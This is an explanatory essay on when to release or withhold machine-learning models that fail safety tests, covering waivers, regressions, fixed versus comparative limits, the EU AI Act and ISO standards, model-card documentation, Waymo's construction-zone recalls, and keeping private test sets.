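It is sometimes right to release a model that fails a release test. Suppose a new camera has made the version on the road miss many more stop signs. A corrected version reports 12 false stop signs when the limit is 10, but withholding it would keep the more dangerous version in use. A waiver makes sense here, provided that the person who grants it isn't the one who has to meet the deadline. The waiver should record who granted it, the reason, the failures accepted and an expiry date. If the board waives the same limit for every release, the limit has no effect.

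### What to do with a model that fails

The obvious response to a failed test is to retrain the model on more examples of the situation it got wrong, keeping the test cases out of the training data. Retraining can make previously correct outputs wrong, so the team has to rerun every test.

The team can also restrict where the model operates. In May 2026 Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because their software could let them drive onto a flooded road, according to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator (*ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway*, 2026). While working on a permanent fix, Waymo limited driving in bad weather and updated its maps. Such restrictions take effect quickly, but they depend on the company knowing where and when the danger exists, and limits based on weather forecasts would not cover a road flooded by a burst pipe.

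The team could also add a check, such as a map of known stop signs or a person who can take over remotely. A check that catches 90% of missed signs overall might catch hardly any at roadworks if it also fails there, so the team should test the classifier and the check together.

If none of this brings the failures below the limit, the team should withhold the model. The old version then stays in use or, if the product is new, people go on doing whatever they did before, which has its own dangers.

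### A better version that fails an old case

Software engineers call it a regression when a new version fails a test that the old one passed. In an example with invented numbers, the team compares two versions of its classifier on 10,000 photographs and on a separate set of temporary stop signs from 60 roadworks.

| Test | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| All errors | 190 of 10,000 | 130 of 10,000 |
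| Missed stop signs | 2 of 1,000 | 1 of 1,000 |
| False stop signs | 5 of 9,000 | 4 of 9,000 |
| Missed temporary stop signs | 0 of 60 | 6 of 60 |

The new version makes almost a third fewer errors on the main test, but it breaks the rule that no abuse case may get worse. Adding the 60 photographs to the main test would hide the problem, because the new version would still have the lower error rate overall.

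The new version may still be worth releasing because it could miss fewer signs overall. If one stop sign in 1,000 is temporary, the measured rates imply that in a million approaches the old version would miss about 2,000 signs and the new one about 1,100, including 100 temporary ones. But the evidence that it is better at other signs is weak, because one miss instead of two could easily be chance. The evidence that it is worse at temporary signs is stronger, because if the versions were equally good at them, all six misses would fall on the same version only about 3% of the time. Releasing it would also shift some of the danger to roadworkers, who don't benefit from its better reading of other signs.

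The team could keep the old version running and have the car stop if either version reports a stop sign. The pair would miss none of the 60 temporary signs and at most one of the 1,000 others. It would report at most nine false stop signs, just inside the limit of 10. Before release, the team should still test the pair on whole approaches, because each extra frame is another chance for a false report from either version.

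A strict rule against regressions works less well for language models, whose answers can vary from run to run. If a model has a 0.2% chance of failing each of 500 severe cases, it has a 63% chance of failing at least one each time the set is run, even when nobody has changed the model. The team should therefore repeat each newly failed case many times on the old and new versions. If both fail equally often, the update didn't cause the problem, although the failure still counts.

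Waymo may also have had a regression. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) concerns cars that stopped for a school bus and then set off again while its red lights were still flashing. The recall covers software released on or after August 20, 2025, which suggests an update introduced the fault. Waymo issued a fix, but most of the violations federal investigators are now examining happened after it, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

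### Fixed limits and comparisons

The thresholds for missed and false stop signs are fixed numbers. A team can instead require the model to do better than the person or system it replaces.

The best argument for a comparison is that refusing to release a model doesn't remove the danger. Suppose human drivers injure 100 people a year on certain routes, driverless cars would injure 60, and the fixed limit is 50. Enforcing the limit would result in 40 more injuries a year than allowing the cars. Doing nothing was also the most dangerous option in Wu and colleagues' medical benchmark, so a limit that kept every AI system out of use could leave patients worse off if they had no doctor to ask.

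The team can check a fixed limit without knowing how often human drivers miss a stop sign in low sun, which perhaps nobody has measured, and without deciding whether "human drivers" includes drunk ones. A fixed limit can also protect particular people. The 60 people who are injured may not be among the 100 who would have been injured by human drivers, and a roadworker hit by a driverless car doesn't benefit from passengers being safer.

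Comparing each version with the previous one can let small increases in the failure rate accumulate. If each release may have a failure rate up to 5% higher than the last, perhaps because the team can't detect smaller differences, ten releases can raise the rate by 63%. The team can prevent this by comparing every version with the same earlier version.

Using both standards makes sense for most products. The model should do at least as well overall as whatever it replaces and stay within fixed limits for severe failures in each important situation. These limits will sometimes block a model that would have reduced total injuries. The safety board can then consider a waiver, with the trade-off in writing.

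### What laws and standards require

The EU's AI Act comes closest to making release thresholds a legal duty. Under Article 9, before companies put high-risk systems on the market, they must test them against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". They must consider the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as well as of intended use. The remaining risk has to be acceptable both for each hazard and overall, so companies can't use a good average to offset one dangerous failure. But the company chooses the metrics and thresholds, and first judges what is acceptable.

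The Act originally applied these duties to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to no later than December 2027 for uses such as screening job applicants, and August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Developers need to check the current date for their product. Article 9 does not apply directly to cars, which the Act leaves to the EU's vehicle approval rules.

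Carmakers rely more on international standards. ISO 26262, the source of the severity ratings, covers faults. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers cars that are dangerous even though nothing has broken, for instance because low sun blinds a camera. It aims for the "absence of unreasonable risk" from such weaknesses and from foreseeable misuse. It requires manufacturers to test the dangerous scenarios they know about and look for others until the remaining risk meets criteria they set themselves. ISO/PAS 8800, from December 2024, extends this approach to AI components. It is a "publicly available specification" (PAS), which ISO can issue faster than a full standard, and it calls for AI-specific safety requirements, tests against them, and monitoring after release. Neither ISO 21448 nor ISO/PAS 8800 sets an acceptable number of missed stop signs, and both are voluntary unless a contract or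 regulator makes them binding.

Guidance on secure development covers only part of what abuse cases describe. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024) adapts an existing framework from NIST, the US standards agency, to AI. The original framework's testing duty is to "scope the testing, design the tests, perform the testing, and document the results". Booth and colleagues call their version "not a checklist to follow" and let organisations weigh risk, cost and feasibility when choosing practices. They also ask organisations to document which parts of a model the practices don't cover. The guidance is voluntary, addresses only cybersecurity and doesn't cover how a finished system is operated.

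The UK's Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, published in January 2025, is voluntary too. Developers who follow it must ensure that released models and systems have been "tested as part of a security assessment process". They still have to decide which attacks to try and how many successful attacks would stop a release. A team could follow both the American and British guidance without testing its classifier in low sun, because low sun is not an attack.

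Regulators can also control products through permits. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes broader data reporting and stricter safety criteria for driverless-car permits. If a car enters an area that officials have closed for an emergency, the department may restrict or suspend the company's permit.

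### What to publish

A team that has tested its abuse cases should publish enough for a buyer to judge whether the model suits their use. An entry for the invented regression might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Situation | Temporary stop sign at roadworks, in daylight |
| Possible harm | The car hits a roadworker or crossing traffic |
| Severity tier | Severe |
| Result | 6 misses at 60 sites (previous version: 0) |
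| Threshold | No failure on a case the previous version passed |
| Decision | Release only with the previous version running as a check |
| Not tested | Signs held by hand, signs at night |

The last row is easy to leave out, but without it a buyer might assume the model can read a sign held by a roadworker.

A natural place for such entries is the model card, a short document that accompanies a model and describes its uses, data and test results. Appel (2025), in *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, notes that the usual format has nine sections and none on security, which appears only indirectly among the ethical risks. She proposes a tenth section with five parts:

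- a risk analysis, including how sensitive the data are, who can use the model and what an attacker could gain;
- the sources of the training and evaluation data, and any protection against tampering;
- protections built into the model;
- measures against stealing the model or extracting its data, such as limits on the number of queries;
- security tests, with their results.

The fifth part comes closest to a record of abuse cases, but it covers only attacks.

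Appel also raises a serious objection to her own idea: a public list of weaknesses may help attackers. A team can reduce this danger by publishing when the model fails and how often, while withholding the inputs that cause the failures. For example, it can warn buyers that some stickers make the classifier miss stop signs without releasing a printable sticker, which would mainly help vandals. The team can give the details to auditors and publish them later if a fix makes them harmless.

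Getting people to complete the section may be harder. In a 2022 study that Appel cites, fewer than half of the models had a card at all, and fewer than 20% of the cards covered risks, limitations and biases. The person who writes the card may also know too little about attacks to complete the section. In interviews with practitioners, nearly two thirds rated security as important or very important, but 24% had not heard of any of the common attacks the researchers mentioned. Appel suggests testing whether her section helps by attacking systems documented with and without it, but she has not yet run this test. Companies could encourage people to complete the section by requiring it before the safety board considers a release.

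### Waymo's construction zones

Even a thorough team will learn of some failures only after release. In 2026 Waymo's taxis repeatedly drove into freeway lanes closed for construction. Waymo gives its account of the spring incidents in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026), and Rivers (2026) covers the autumn incidents in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

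| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | Six entries into planned roadworks in Phoenix, past signs closing the ramps |
| May 18 | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| May 19 | Waymo's Field Safety Committee restricts freeway driving |
| June 8 | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| June 25 | Freeway driving begins to resume with new software |
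| October 1 to November 6 | Eight more incidents in closed lanes |
| November 9 | Three more incidents |
| November 11 | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| November 19 | Waymo files another recall for closed lanes, with no final fix |

The November order came after a Waymo car tried to pass police who were slowing freeway traffic. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the California DMV called the repeated entries into construction zones "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then halted freeway rides in all its markets. It reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn incidents in closed lanes.

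Several abuse cases can be drawn from the spring report. Waymo attributed the May incidents to cars that failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Photographs of cones could test only recognition. The priority failure appears only when another hazard, perhaps a slow lorry, makes the closed lane look like the safer choice, so testing it requires a simulated or staged approach to a construction zone with both hazards present. Further cases based on the Phoenix incidents should place ramp closure signs in different positions.

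In June, Waymo's update improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority and made cars slow down when they might be in one. The company also improved its handling of planned roadworks and gave remote staff more ability to help. These measures were not enough to prevent the later incidents, and the reason is unclear. The update may have fixed only the closures seen in spring, a later update may have undone it, or the failure rate may have fallen while the cars met more closures. There were 13 entries in the 38 days from April 11 to May 18 and 11 in the 40 days from October 1 to November 9. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the software had improved without knowing how many closures the cars passed correctly.

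Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that the restrictions will last until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action. The best evidence would be tests on closures that the developers hadn't seen while writing the fix.

Waymo's other November recall also makes a good abuse case. A car was following a police officer's directions at an intersection when something blocked its view of the officer, and it then had a collision. The car apparently stopped following the directions once it could no longer see the officer, much like the invented car that releases its brakes when a van hides the stop sign. Waymo finished updating its software for this problem on November 6, before it filed the recall.

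### An 82% reduction and a freeway ban

These incidents happened to a fleet with a very good overall record. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes the company's figure of 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. Combined with the 82% reduction, that figure implies about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,025 for human drivers.

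The average would have looked nearly as good if the construction-zone incidents had caused injuries, or even killed roadworkers. If each of the 13 entries in April and May had caused an injury crash and the comparison had counted them all, Waymo would have had about 198 injury crashes instead of 185, and the reduction would have been 81% instead of 82%. The comparison also leaves freeways out of its human crash rates, so it is weak evidence about freeway driving.

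The reduction in crashes also varies by city. In the independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Waymo's crash rate was lower than human drivers' by 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles, but only 35% in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026).

By the comparative standard, the ban may do harm, because some passengers will take cars with human drivers instead. Whether it does depends on Waymo's crash rate on freeways, which the overall figure doesn't give. But the ban left the cars on city streets, where most of the evidence for Waymo's safety comes from, and removed them from the roads where the known failure kept recurring, as Waymo itself had done in May.

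### When developers know the tests too well

Once an incident becomes a test, developers can tune the model to it. Suppose a model fails 40 of 400 abuse cases, or 10%, and the developers study the 40 failures and correct every one. If half of the improvement carries over to new cases of the same kind, the suite shows no failures while the model still fails 5% of those new cases. This can happen without cheating, and even if no test case enters the training data. Abuse-case suites are especially vulnerable because they are small and developers examine each severe failure closely.

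A private set of cases shows how much the familiar suite has come to understate failures. For example, a model might fail none of the 400 familiar cases but 20 of 400 private ones. The comparison is valid only if both sets are equally hard. Somebody outside the development team should keep the private cases and run them. Reporting only a pass or a fail for each tier keeps the cases useful for longer, because developers can't correct failures they haven't seen. But developers also can't learn from those failures, so after a serious one it may be worth showing them the case and writing a replacement.

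Private cases become less useful over time too, because a team learns something from the results each time it rejects one version and submits another. The team should limit how often it runs them and replace some on a regular schedule, for example a quarter each year. It should also add cases after any important change, such as a different camera or the first winter in a snowy city. When the team replaces cases, it should run the same model on the old and new sets. Otherwise, it can't tell whether a jump in the failure rate comes from harder tests or a worse model.

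Familiar cases are still useful as regression tests, because failing a case that developers have worked on for a year is a clear warning. Passing one is weak evidence that the model will handle new situations well.

Field incidents need care when a team divides them between development and private testing, because several may come from the same place. Waymo's seven entries on May 18 may all have happened at the same closure. If the team had given developers four of them and kept three for a private test, the software could have passed by recognising that closure. Keeping the whole Phoenix group private while developers worked on the Bay Area group would have made a harder test and a better guide to how the cars would behave in October.
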